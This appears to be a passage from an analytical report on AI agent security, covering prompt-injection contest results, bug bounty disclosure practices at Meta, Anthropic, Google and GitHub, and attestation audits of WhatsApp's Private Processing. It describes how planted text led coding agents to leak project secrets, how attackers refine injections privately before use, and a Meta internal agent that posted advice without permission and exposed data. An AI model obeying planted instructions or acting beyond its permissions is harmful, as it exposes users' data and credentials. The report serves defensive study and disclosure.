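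Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report attack success rates from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Employees of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, whose models were tested, co-wrote the paper, but participants saw the models only under random names, which made it difficult to favour one.

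These rates don't measure how likely an agent is to act against its user. The contest was in some ways easier for attackers than real life. They could read the conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas a criminal who emails a stranger has to guess. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't build up an attack over several messages. A few skilled people contributed a large share of the attacks. The contest tested models in simulated settings, without safeguards such as Sentinel, and newer models have replaced some of those tested. OpenAI's dots, for instance, run on a later model than the two from the GPT-5 family in the contest.

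The comparison between models is more reliable than the rates, because most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers and their order changed little during the contest. The seventeenfold difference between the best and the worst is large enough to matter to someone choosing an agent, and no bounty has produced a comparable figure.

According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026, with further rounds up to August. New scenarios and current models matter because a fixed set of attacks soon goes out of date. Developers can train a model to refuse the known attacks, which raises its score even if a new attack would work just as well as before.

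On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with its biggest contest so far, Indirect Prompt Injection Black. The contest offered $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the targets as production agent harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and controls what it can do. If Gray Swan publishes success rates from this contest, they should therefore be better evidence about real products than the earlier rates are.

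Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The best performer on the original platform was a Melbourne lawyer who was good at persuading models to break their rules. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, because the attacker has to set up the web page or forum post that the agent will read. Fredrikson has a commercial interest in saying that good attackers are scarce, since Gray Swan sells access to them. If he is right, success rates will fall partly because the attackers are getting worse, and a contest with few successes will be as ambiguous as a bounty with few findings.

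### Three hundred failures in a row

Suppose a company's testers attack its agent 300 times and never succeed. If the true success rate is r, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 attempts, the company can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%.

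A 1% success rate is high when attacks are frequent. Over 100 attacks, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. One person might face 100 attacks over several years, or a criminal might send them to 100 people in one morning. To keep the chance of any success in 100 attacks below 5%, the rate would have to be no more than about 0.05%, and to show this, testers would need to see about 5,800 attacks fail in a row.

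The same arithmetic applies to the contest results. At the 0.5% success rate recorded for Claude Opus 4.5, 100 independent attacks have a 39% chance of at least one success. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5%, ten attacks have a 59% chance, and 100 would almost certainly produce at least one success.

### Attackers who practise first

All of these calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. That assumption can fail on both sides. If the company's testers sent 300 slightly different wordings of one idea, the model probably refused them all for the same reason, so the test provides much less evidence than 300 independent attempts would. The 1% bound then applies to that idea and is little evidence about any other.

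Attackers learn from failure. They see what the agent did, change the text and try again, so the two-hundredth attempt may have a much better chance than the first. They also reuse what works. In the second contest, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical successful attacks, across 21 scenarios and nine models, that presented the whole conversation as a simulation with a control panel. Dziemian and colleagues noticed that successes against some models rose sharply at certain points, and suggest that participants had discovered an effective strategy and begun to apply it everywhere.

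The average success rate can be a poor guide to a victim's risk. A criminal with an account can attack their own agent in private until something works, which takes about 200 attempts on average at a success rate of 0.5%. They can then send only the successful attack to other people. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those against the Claude and GPT families worked at least half the time. An attack tested in this way may therefore have a chance of success closer to 50% than to 0.5% when it reaches a victim.

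Defences that look perfect in a fixed test can fail against attacks adapted to them. Dziemian and colleagues point to work by Nasr and others in 2025, in which adaptive attacks easily got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. The developers had presumably measured that rate honestly, but using attacks that were not adapted to their defences.

A low success rate still helps, because it makes practice slower and more expensive for attackers. They needed about seventeen times as many attempts per success against Opus 4.5 as against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and each extra attempt gives the company another chance to notice. Meta, for example, could look for accounts whose agents repeatedly encounter planted instructions and suspend those accounts before their owners find an instruction that works. This would risk suspending honest bounty hunters too.

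## What happens after a report

After a researcher reports a flaw, the company can usually work out how long the attack was possible and whose data it put at risk. Users could act on that information, for example by changing a password, but they learn it only if somebody publishes it. How much they learn depends on how the company rated the flaw, what it repaired and whether it issued a notice.

### Where SEV-2 ranks

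On 25 September 2026, less than three weeks after the launch, the technology news site The Information revealed a flaw in Muse that Meta hadn't announced. A researcher had reported through the bounty that an attacker could get into a user's VM. The Information had seen an internal incident report in which Meta rated the flaw SEV-2. A Meta spokesperson confirmed that the first rating was a mistake and that Meta had lowered it to SEV-3.

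News outlets disagreed about what the first rating, SEV-2, meant. Asianet Newsable calls it Meta's second-highest level, while Reuters calls it the third-highest of five in The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*. Reuters is almost certainly right, because Meta rated a different incident Sev 1, which The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* describes as the second-highest level. That would make SEV-2 third and SEV-3 fourth. The confusion may come from an older scale. According to *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), Facebook once had only three levels, with SEV1 at the top and SEV2 second.

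The Sev 1 incident gives some idea of what Meta considers worse. An internal AI agent posted advice on a staff forum without permission, and an employee followed it. For nearly two hours, employees could open company and user data they weren't authorized to see. Meta said nobody misused the user data, but it was actually exposed, whereas the Muse flaw only made exposure possible.

Under Facebook's older scale, engineers never lowered a rating because a repair was going well. If that rule still applies, the downgrade means that Meta had decided the flaw was less serious, not that it had fixed anything. Meta hasn't said why, but the most likely reason is that the attacker needed a lot of help from the victim.

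A company's own investigation can also raise a rating. In January 2026 Rony K Roy reported what looked like a limited flaw in Meta's controls on access to customer support data. Further investigation showed that it affected several support channels, and Meta paid him $78,000, according to Paubox's *Meta fixes broken access control flaw and pays researcher $78,000*. Outsiders could hardly have checked either change of rating, because Meta held the evidence.

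### Whether a click counts as protection

To exploit the September flaw, an attacker had to trick a user into asking Muse to summarise or process a link to a malicious page. The user then had to press "allow" on a message that contained a security notice. Meta responded by making its warnings about malicious sites clearer and more prominent. The press reports mention no other fix.

Security engineers conventionally use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale from 0 to 10, which gives a flaw a lower score if the victim has to do something. Under version 3.1, a flaw that lets a stranger easily take full control of a system over the internet scores 9.8 ("critical") if the victim does nothing and 8.8 ("high") if the victim has to act. A flaw that requires the victim to act still counts as a flaw. For instance, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a Chrome flaw from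 July 2026 that requires user action and has both a score and a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability.

A lower rating makes sense for an attack that requires the user to act, because each extra step reduces the number of victims. Suppose a criminal sends a malicious link to 100,000 Muse users, 5% of them ask Muse to summarise it, and 10% of those press "allow". The criminal gets into 500 VMs. If the attack worked as soon as Muse read the message, the number could be close to 100,000, and engineers who could fix only one flaw at a time should fix that one first. The user may also have information that Muse lacks, such as whether the sender is a friend.

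But 500 stolen inboxes would still be a serious breach. The first of the two steps, asking an agent to summarise a link, is ordinary use and isn't careless. The second is a poor safeguard if people don't understand what they are allowing. Most people think reading a web page is harmless, and a warning that a site looks suspicious may not tell them that a stranger could get their emails. The attacker also writes the message that comes with the link, and can raise both percentages by making it persuasive.

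The need for a click should therefore lower the estimate of how many people an attack will harm, but not of how badly it will harm each of them. The size of the reduction depends on the share of users who press "allow", which Meta can measure but hasn't published. If the clearer warning cut that share from 10% to 5%, the imaginary criminal would still get into 250 VMs.

### Aonan Guan's three reports

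Aonan Guan, a security engineer, found that one kind of prompt injection worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns. These agents are tools for programmers, but like consumer agents, they read text from strangers, have access to secrets and can take actions. They run on GitHub Actions, a service that starts programs automatically when something happens in a software project. Guan planted instructions in places where outsiders can write, such as the title of a proposed change, and the agents revealed the project's passwords and access keys.

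He tested Anthropic's agent first, then tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The table draws on his account, which ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces, and on SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| | Anthropic: Claude Code Security Review | Google: Gemini CLI Action | GitHub: Copilot Agent |
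|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | $100 | $1,337 | $500 |
| Company's reply | Critical, 9.4 out of 10, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Accepted the report | At first a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, later a known limitation of the design |
| Change | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
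| CVE | None | None | None |

A bug's severity score may have little to do with the reward. Anthropic raised the score for Guan's attack from 9.3 to 9.4 after asking him whether it could also steal GitHub access tokens, then paid him $100, less than a tenth of what Google paid him.

In the companies' defence, GitHub Actions by default doesn't give a project's secrets to changes proposed from a stranger's copy of the project, so the danger depended partly on how each project had set up its tools. Anthropic can also argue that it never promised protection against such attacks. But it sold the agent for reviewing proposed changes, which many projects accept from anybody, so the agent's inability to handle strangers' text safely was a serious limitation that users needed to know about.

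GitHub closed Guan's report, saying the issue posed no significant security risk. He replied with evidence from the product's code that GitHub had built protections against this kind of theft, and that he had got past them. GitHub reopened the report and paid him. A less experienced researcher might have given up after the first answer, leaving a closed report in GitHub's records instead of a confirmed flaw.

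None of the three companies published a security advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid in November, but Guan's full account appeared only in April 2026. Projects often stay on one version of a tool so that an update can't break their work. The owners of these projects received no notice to change versions, and the scanners many companies use to find known vulnerabilities had no CVE to search for.

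### Repairs without a public record

A CVE lets people check whether the version of the software they run has a known flaw, which is useful for programs that customers install. With a cloud agent such as Muse, the company fixes the software on its own servers, and every user gets the fix at once. The company can argue that a notice would be pointless because users have nothing to install.

Users may still have a lot to do after Meta repairs its servers. If an attacker could have copied their access tokens, they need to disconnect and reconnect the affected accounts. If their passwords were at risk, they need to change them. An attacker who used NebuSec's method could have altered what Muse remembers about its user, so anyone who opened suspicious links that month might want to check those memories. To decide which steps to take, users need to know when the flaw existed, what it exposed, and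 whether Meta's records show that anyone used it.

The public usually learns about a flaw after the company has fixed it, as happened with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. In late December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia discovered that any logged-in user could get other people's stored prompts and responses because Meta AI didn't check who owned them. His company, AppSecure, explains the flaw in *Bug Bounty Research*. Meta fixed it within about a month and paid him $10,000, and the story became public about six months after the fix. TechRadar's *Meta patches worrying security bug which could have exposed user AI prompts* reports no sign that criminals had used the flaw.

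| Flaw | Repair | Public | Source of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's prompts in Meta AI | January 2025 | July 2025 | The finder |
| Customer support data | April 2026 | July 2026 | The finder |
| VM escapes in Muse | From late August 2026 | October 2026 | Leaked internal posts |
| Malicious link and "allow" in Muse | Clearer warning, September 2026 | September 2026 | Leaked incident report |
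| Trusted header in Muse | Before launch | November 2026 | Meta |
| NebuSec's attack on Muse | Before publication, according to NebuSec | November 2026 | The finder |

Meta announced only one of these six flaws before anyone else did. The six aren't a fair sample of how often Meta publishes, since no table can include flaws that nobody disclosed, but they show how much the public depends on researchers who want credit and employees who talk to journalists.

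When Meta's staff find a flaw in another company's code, Meta's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets a default window of 90 days before disclosure, which Meta may extend. Meta sets itself no such deadline when researchers find a flaw in its own products.

Users may not learn about a flaw even when it receives a CVE. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a network sandbox meant to limit it to approved addresses. Because of one flaw, the sandbox allowed all traffic when it was set to block all traffic. Anthropic fixed the flaw in November 2025, but the CVE was issued under the name of a software library inside Claude Code that few users have heard of. Guan complains in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* that teams with this setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off" for more than five weeks.

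Guan later found a second way past the same sandbox. Anthropic marked his report as a duplicate. It said its own staff had already found the flaw and released a fix on 31 March 2026, three days before he reported it. Anthropic assigned no CVE and didn't mention the flaw in its release notes. The library's code is public, so anyone can look up the change, which Anthropic dates to 27 March. Researchers have no such record for checking Meta's decision when it marks a Muse report as a duplicate.

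This gap left others to warn users. ThaiCERT, Thailand's national computer emergency team, told people to update in *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, which cites SecurityWeek's article as its source. Anthropic does assign CVEs to some Claude Code flaws, though. By August 2026 it had assigned one to another flaw, in which prompt injection could let an attacker run code and steal credentials, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. Companies can therefore use the CVE system for flaws that involve prompt injection.

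Other companies also lose information when findings aren't published. NebuSec first got into Muse through the browser that turns pages into documents, and any company whose agent produces PDFs may have made a similar mistake. Engineers at those companies could check for it only because NebuSec published its findings. TechRadar calls the Sentinel weakness that NebuSec used "previously discovered". If Meta already knew about it, a public notice might have warned makers of similar filters earlier, but it would also have told criminals about a weakness that hadn't been fixed.

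### One attack and its class

A company can block the attack described in a report while leaving its users exposed to similar ones. After Guan's report, Anthropic stopped its agent from using the one command he had relied on, and Google strengthened its model's instructions to ignore planted commands. Both agents could still access secrets and read text written by strangers, and Guan argues that an attacker could get the same result another way. He told SecurityWeek that he hadn't attempted a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so his prediction is well founded but hasn't been demonstrated.

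He recommends that companies list the few commands a task requires and forbid everything else, rather than block only the commands known to be dangerous. An agent that only summarises bug reports, for example, doesn't need permission to change the project. The company then doesn't have to foresee each attack, but the agent is less useful when someone asks for something the list doesn't allow.

Meta has made both broad and narrow repairs to Muse. When it fixed the trusted header, it stopped trusting local requests in general, which should also prevent similar attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Its repair for the page that imitated browsing-tool messages was narrower. Meta says this repair detects 100 variations, which is better than blocking one page, but eWEEK noted that Meta gave no false-positive rate.

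To show that it had dealt with the whole class, Meta could ask people who had never seen the classifiers' training examples to write new attacks of the same kind. It could then publish how many got through and how many harmless pages the classifiers flagged.

The second number matters because malicious pages are rare. Suppose Muse reads 10 million pages in a day, and 100 of them contain planted instructions. A classifier that catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pages would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If each alarm produced a warning, about 99 in 100 warnings would be false, and users would quickly learn to press "allow". This would undo much of the benefit of the clearer warnings Meta introduced in September. Meta could avoid the false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

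### Reports written by machines

All this work depends on somebody recognising a real flaw among many false ones. Language models have made that harder, because anyone can now produce a fluent, detailed report without understanding the product or testing anything. One example is the fabricated report that took up part of a weekend at Sophos.

Meta's available figures don't show a collapse in report quality up to the end of 2025. According to its review of 2024 and *15th anniversary 2025* (2025), submissions rose by about 3,000 in 2025, and valid reports rose by about a third, roughly the same rate as total submissions. If AI tools wrote many of the extra 3,000, those reports were apparently no worse on average than the rest.

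The tools have since become much better at finding real flaws, so companies can't dismiss every report that a machine wrote. Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Assetnote, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a way to run code on sites that use WordPress, a popular program for publishing websites. The security newsletter tl;dr sec reports that this took about $25 and ten hours of computing time. Brokers pay $500,000 for such a flaw, according to the title of Kues's article.

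AI tools have made reports easy to write, but companies still need as much time to check them. If people use these tools to send 5,000 plausible but worthless reports about one product, and a staff member needs half an hour to reject each one, the work takes 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Real reports wait in the same queue, and tired staff are more likely to dismiss one as GitHub dismissed Guan's.

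Companies can also use AI to sort reports, but a good report of a prompt injection normally includes the injected text, which is designed to take control of a model that reads it. The sorting system should therefore not be able to close reports, pay rewards or open other researchers' submissions without a person's approval.

Platforms such as HackerOne, which handled Guan's reports to Anthropic and GitHub, can also check the identity of people who submit reports. This makes it harder to get around a ban or a limit on reports per person by using a new name. It doesn't stop people from sending worthless reports under their own names, and it may drive away researchers who have good reasons to stay anonymous. It may also exclude teenagers, whom Meta admits from the age of 14 but who may have no official ID. Requiring evidence that a machine can check, such as a test that runs against the researcher's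 own account, is a better filter. This works well for a missing permission check, but less well for a prompt injection that succeeds one time in ten.

### Proposals for sharing reports

Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier called for a safe harbour for AI research, published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* in 2025. The paper argues that the reporting of flaws in general-purpose AI lags far behind the practice in software security. It proposes that researchers use a standard report and follow common rules of engagement. It also calls for companies to run disclosure programs with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers, and for the industry to build shared infrastructure for passing reports on to everyone the flaws may affect.

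Guan's case shows what the third proposal could achieve. Anthropic had his report in October 2025, while GitHub didn't pay for its version until March 2026. The companies learned they were exposed because Guan and his colleagues tested each agent and wrote to each company. A coordinating body could have alerted Google, GitHub and the makers of other agents in the first week. At present, when someone finds a weakness that many products share, only the companies they have the time and interest to contact learn of it.

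A standard report form would help with triage too, if it recorded the product's version, the safeguards in force, the actions required of the victim, and the number of attempts and successes. Staff could then compare an attack that worked three times in ten with one that worked nine times in ten. But a language model can easily fill in a form with an invented flaw, and if companies shared the same form, one person could send the same false report to twenty of them. The form would save time only if somebody checked the evidence before passing the report on.

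A broad scope can also bring in too many reports. Companies wrote many of their exclusions to keep the number manageable, and a program that accepts any harmful behaviour by a model will receive many complaints about answers somebody disliked. Longpre and colleagues want disclosure programs that borrow from bug bounties. A company could accept reports about a wide range of harms and pay for only some of them, but it would still have to read them all.

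The most serious objection to sharing reports is that they could help criminals. Publishing the details of a conventional bug does limited damage to customers who have installed the fix. Prompt injection has no complete fix, so a detailed report of an attack that works on several agents could remain useful to criminals for a long time. A shared collection of unrepaired flaws would also be an attractive target for theft. These are good reasons to delay publishing the attack text and to limit who can read it, but not to withhold everything. A company can tell users which dates and data a flaw affected, and what they should do about it, without explaining how to carry out the attack.

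Companies also have a commercial reason not to disclose flaws. A company that publishes 50 looks less secure than a competitor that publishes none, even if the competitor has more. Meta took some of this risk when it described five findings in November, and headlines focused on a $300,000 flaw in Muse. If every maker of agents had to publish the same basic facts, disclosure would no longer put one company at a disadvantage. A voluntary scheme can't guarantee this, because the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to join.

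## Attestation and independent audits

Users who can't count on a company to disclose its flaws can look for evidence that depends less on its word. The company can, for instance, build its servers so that employees can't get into them to read users' email, and the hardware reports to each user's phone which program is running. It can also let an outside firm read its source code. Meta did both for Private Processing, the WhatsApp system that runs AI models on private messages, and has promised to do both for Muse.

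### How attestation works

WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them. But a model on Meta's servers can't summarise an unread group chat without reading it. Meta therefore runs the model in a trusted execution environment, in this case an entire VM. An AMD processor encrypts the VM's memory with a key that the rest of the machine never receives, and the NVIDIA chip that runs the model has a similar mode.

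This wouldn't be enough by itself, because Meta chooses the program inside the VM and could choose one that copies every message. Remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running, addresses this problem. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), in its version of October 2026, describes an exchange that goes roughly like this:

1. When the VM starts, a small security processor on the AMD chip computes a hash of the firmware, the Linux kernel and the settings Linux starts with. A hash is a short string that serves as a fingerprint, since changing even one character of the software would change it. This first layer of software then checks the hashes of everything it loads.
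2. The user's phone asks to connect and sends a random number that it has just generated.
3. The VM creates a pair of encryption keys, one public and one private. The security processor signs a report that contains the measurement from step 1 and is tied to both the public key and the phone's random number. Its signing key is unique to that chip.
4. The phone checks that AMD vouches for the chip's key, that the random number is the one it sent, and that the chip's firmware is recent enough.
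5. The phone checks for a signature from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, confirming that the measured software appears in a log Cloudflare keeps. It also checks that the entry hasn't expired and that Meta hasn't revoked it.
6. Only then does the phone send the messages, encrypted so that only the VM can read them.

The random number stops an attacker from reusing an old report. Tying the report to the public key stops an attacker from passing on a genuine VM's report and then reading the messages with a different key.

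Someone with physical access to a machine might defeat its protections, so Meta also tries to stop anyone from directing a particular person's messages to a particular machine. While Meta's system selects a virtual machine, the phone's request passes through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's internet address. The phone uses a token to show that it belongs to a WhatsApp user without revealing which one. An insider who had broken into one machine would therefore get messages from random users, but would find it very hard to get those of a particular person, such as a journalist.

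### What a matching measurement proves

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. If Meta's engineers introduce a bug, the processor measures it along with the rest of the code, and every phone accepts the result because the log lists that version. NebuSec's attack on Muse began with a flaw in the browser that exports documents. Attestation wouldn't have prevented the attack, since the flawed browser was the one Meta meant to run.

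Attestation doesn't prevent prompt injection either. Meta hired the security company NCC Group to review Private Processing. In the resulting report, *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) write that prompt injection isn't a serious risk for WhatsApp's summaries, because the model can't send messages or take other sensitive actions. They say the worst outcome would be an incorrect summary.

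But they also found that planted text could leak a conversation. Someone who joins a group chat late can't see the earlier messages, but they could post text that made the model add a link to another member's summary. If that member clicked the link, it could send the conversation to the newcomer. The report lists this flaw as fixed. A phone checking the attestation would have found nothing wrong, because the server was running the program in the log.

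Attestation is also easier for a program that never changes while it runs. In Private Processing, the VM loads the application once, at startup, and has to restart to load another version. It keeps no messages after a session ends. Muse's agent, by contrast, installs software, remembers its user for months and, as Sheasha puts it, "edits itself". A measurement taken at startup can't cover tools the agent writes afterward. It could still cover Sentinel, the credential store and the kernel, which matter most because they are supposed to contain the agent when it misbehaves.

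Attestation can turn some promises about employees into claims that outsiders can check. For example, engineers need error reports from their servers, but an error report could easily contain part of a user's message. Private Processing has a filter that lets out only the kinds of text-based log message that Meta has approved. The filter's rules are part of the measured software, so a researcher who has a copy of the software can read them. If Meta loosened the rules, the measurement would change, and phones would reject the new version until Meta added it to the transparency log.

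The phone's checks still depend partly on Meta, because Meta wrote the app that performs them. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that WhatsApp's source code isn't public. Meta considers the app open to inspection because anyone can take the finished program apart, but doing so takes a lot of work, and users mostly have to trust Meta and the app stores to deliver a version that works as described.

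### What the log adds

Without a log, Meta could write a version of the server software that copies messages, run it for one afternoon and delete it. With the log, phones would refuse this version unless Cloudflare had recorded it, and the record might prompt someone to ask what it was for. The log therefore works as a deterrent, and its value depends on whether entries are permanent and whether anyone can examine the software they refer to.

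A common way to make entries permanent is a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash. If the log's keeper removed or altered an old entry, that hash would change, and anyone who had kept an earlier copy of the hash could notice. Meta's documents used the term "inclusion proofs", which usually implies a structure of this kind. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Cloudflare was only signing and publishing the entries, and called the wording slightly misleading. Meta now states in a footnote that the log is "not a Merkle-tree-based transparency ledger". Cloudflare dates and numbers the entries, but users have to trust it not to rewrite them. As the reviewers note, Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, so users' main protection is the damage to Cloudflare's reputation if it were caught helping Meta cheat.

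A log entry is only a hash, so researchers can't tell from it what the software does. In April 2025 Meta promised to give researchers the VM's software and to publish the source code of some components, including the code that checks attestations. Under the current rules, Meta releases the programs to "eligible researchers" but keeps the models and their standing instructions private. It may also delay a release, typically for up to 90 days, if the software contains a security fix that a supplier hasn't announced yet. During that time, phones can accept software that outside researchers can't yet examine.

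Researchers who receive only the finished program have to work out what it does from machine instructions. If Meta published all the source code and a reproducible build process, which always turns the same source into exactly the same program, researchers could read the code, build it themselves and compare the hash with the log. Bakos Lang and colleagues recommend this for every part of the system. Trail of Bits, a second security company that reviewed the system, reports in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* that Meta has made progress but that full reproducibility remains difficult.

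Entries also need an expiry date, because an attacker might choose an old version with a known flaw. Meta updates the basic VM software weekly and lets entries for it expire after some weeks, while entries for models last for months. Meta can also revoke an entry early. It publishes a list of revoked software every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list is valid for 24 hours, so Meta can block a dangerous version within about a day of deciding to.

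### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple brought this approach to a mass market in 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose software appears in a public log. In October 2024 Apple invited all researchers to examine the system. It published images of the server software and the source code of some components, and provided a virtual research environment for running the software on their own Macs. It offered up to $1 million for the most serious kind of remote attack, more than three times Meta's maximum for Muse.

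The research environment may be worth more than the larger reward. Researchers looking for a VM escape in Muse have good reason to stop at their own VM, but with a copy on their own computer they can't hurt anybody and can go as far as their skill allows. However, a copy doesn't include everything around the real servers. The trusted-header flaw in Muse appeared when Meta added a second layer of proxies, and a researcher with only a copy of the VM's software could easily have missed it.

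Apple also designs the chips in these servers, so it uses its own hardware to attest to its own software. In Meta's system, AMD's signature authenticates the chip, and Meta couldn't fake an attestation report without AMD's help or a flaw in AMD's design. This separation is an advantage for Meta's users. It would matter less to Apple's customers, because they already rely on Apple for the phone and its operating system.

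### Two reviews of WhatsApp's Private Processing

The outside firm NCC Group began reviewing Meta's system in late January 2025 and spent 115 person-days on it. Its team, Bakos Lang and colleagues, mainly read the app and server source code that Meta gave them. They also ran some tests in development environments and could question Meta's engineers in a dedicated chat group. Trail of Bits also completed an audit before the launch.

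| | Bakos Lang and colleagues, for NCC Group | Trail of Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 21 | 28 |
| Most serious | 3 of medium risk | 8 of high severity |
| Fixed | 16 | 16 |
| Partly fixed | None | 4 |
| Left open | 5 | 8 |

The two companies rate flaws in their own ways, so the table doesn't show that Trail of Bits found worse ones.

One of NCC Group's medium-risk findings concerned the relay that hides users from Meta. Phones were getting the settings they needed to use the relay, including an encryption key, from Meta itself. Meta could have given different settings to one group of internet addresses and then recognised that group's traffic when it arrived. Phones now get the settings from Fastly, with a signature and an expiry date.

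The second finding was that phones checked Cloudflare's signature but not its age, so an attacker could have kept using an old version with a known flaw. Meta added an expiry period, which was 90 days when the reviewers checked the fix. The third was that the machine hosting the VM could attach a virtual network card to it. The VM would have switched the card on automatically, and data could have left by this unplanned route. By 11 April 2025 the reviewers had confirmed that Meta had fixed all three.

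Trail of Bits explains four of its findings in detail, but its summary doesn't rate their severity. Each of the four would have let an attacker use a compromised system while the phone's checks still passed.

When the VM started, it read some settings from a file that the measurement didn't cover. Linux has a setting that makes programs load extra code. A malicious insider at Meta could have used it to load code that copied every message, and phones would still have received the correct measurement. Meta now restricts what the settings can contain and checks for the dangerous ones.

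AMD regularly fixes flaws in the firmware of its security processor, and researchers have published ways to extract encryption keys from older versions. WhatsApp checked the firmware version, but it relied on the number in the attestation report, which compromised firmware could have falsified. The app now reads the version from a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware can't forge.

The attestation report originally included nothing supplied by the phone requesting it, so an attacker who broke into one VM once could have copied its report and keys and set up a fake server anywhere in the world. Phones would have sent their messages to that server indefinitely. Meta added the random number in step 2 in response to this finding.

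When a computer starts, its operating system reads tables that describe the available devices. The measurement didn't cover these tables either, so an attacker who controlled the host machine could have listed a fake device in them, and the VM would have let that device read its memory. Meta changed the startup software to verify the tables.

### Could outsiders have found these flaws?

An outsider with only a phone would probably have had the best chance of finding the reusable reports. They could have connected to the server several times, compared the reports and noticed that nothing in them came from the phone. They could also have found the version check flaw by taking apart the app, which anybody can download, but proving that the flaw mattered would have required a processor with vulnerable firmware.

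The unmeasured settings and the hardware tables would have been much harder to find. Only someone who controls the host machine can change them, and nothing a user types into WhatsApp would reveal them. A skilled researcher with a copy of the VM's software could have seen that it reads the settings file. Without a copy or the source code, a researcher would have had little information to work from. Researchers who attack the launch version of Muse are mostly in this position, which is a good reason not to treat its bounty as a substitute for an audit.

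Even auditors with source code miss things. Two of the four flaws that Trail of Bits describes, the settings file and the version check, also appear to be on NCC Group's list. The hardware tables don't appear there. If NCC Group found half of all 28 flaws on Trail of Bits' list, the two companies had 14 in common. The method that uses duplicates to estimate how many flaws remain would then give

21 × 28 / 14 = 42 flaws in total.

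Together the companies would have found 35 of the flaws, leaving about seven that neither found. This estimate is very rough because it relies on four flaws that Trail of Bits chose as lessons for other engineers. Meta may also have fixed some flaws between the two reviews. But it would be surprising if two teams with such different lists had found every flaw.

The two auditors also judged the settings file differently. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated it a low risk and described an attacker changing network addresses, whereas Trail of Bits described an insider loading malicious code. Someone who read only the first report could reasonably have concluded that the problem was minor, so a second audit is useful even when it covers the same code.

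### What the reviews left open

Meta left eight findings open after Trail of Bits' audit, all of them low-severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. Five findings remained after NCC Group's review, and Meta accepted the risk of four. One was that somebody watching the network can learn the length of an encrypted message, which may reveal something about it. Another was that the VM stores the private key for its connections without further encryption, so an attacker who got inside the VM could take it. Meta replied that the key is short-lived, and later shortened its life further by tying certificates to individual requests.

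Meta was still working on the fifth, rated low, when the review ended. It concerns how a phone can tell whether a genuine AMD chip belongs to Meta or to an attacker who bought one. According to Trail of Bits, Meta has since begun publishing the identities of its authorised machines in the external log.

Better code from Meta can't remove the risk in the hardware. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that the system's guarantees rest mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies that are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". AMD says its technology isn't meant to stop some attacks, including ones that infer secrets from how a program uses the processor's cache. Trail of Bits adds that the technology doesn't fully protect against advanced physical attacks. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, advises organisations to adopt confidential computing (the general name for this approach) only when the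 expected security benefits exceed the costs. It also wants providers to make everything the protection depends on open to attestation, which the settings file and the hardware tables were not.

The system is still useful despite these reservations. An insider who wants to read WhatsApp summaries now has to defeat a processor's defences or get a malicious version of the software past several colleagues and into a log, which is far harder than opening a file protected only by company policy.

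### The Confidential VM for Muse

Meta (2026) promised a Confidential VM for later in the year. It would encrypt the entire VM, including the user's conversations with Muse, with a key that only the user holds.

After seeing a draft of the technical white paper, WIRED reported in an article reposted by Fast Feed that each VM would run in a trusted execution environment and that users would manage the keys on their own devices. Meta would publish the VM's programs and a transparency log, and would give selected security firms access to the source code for regular audits. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, is working on the project with Meta. At launch, Meta gave no dates for publishing the design or for the audits, according to AI Central.

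The Confidential VM is meant to keep Meta's employees out by technical means as well as by policy. If it works as planned, it would also help protect Muse against some other threats.

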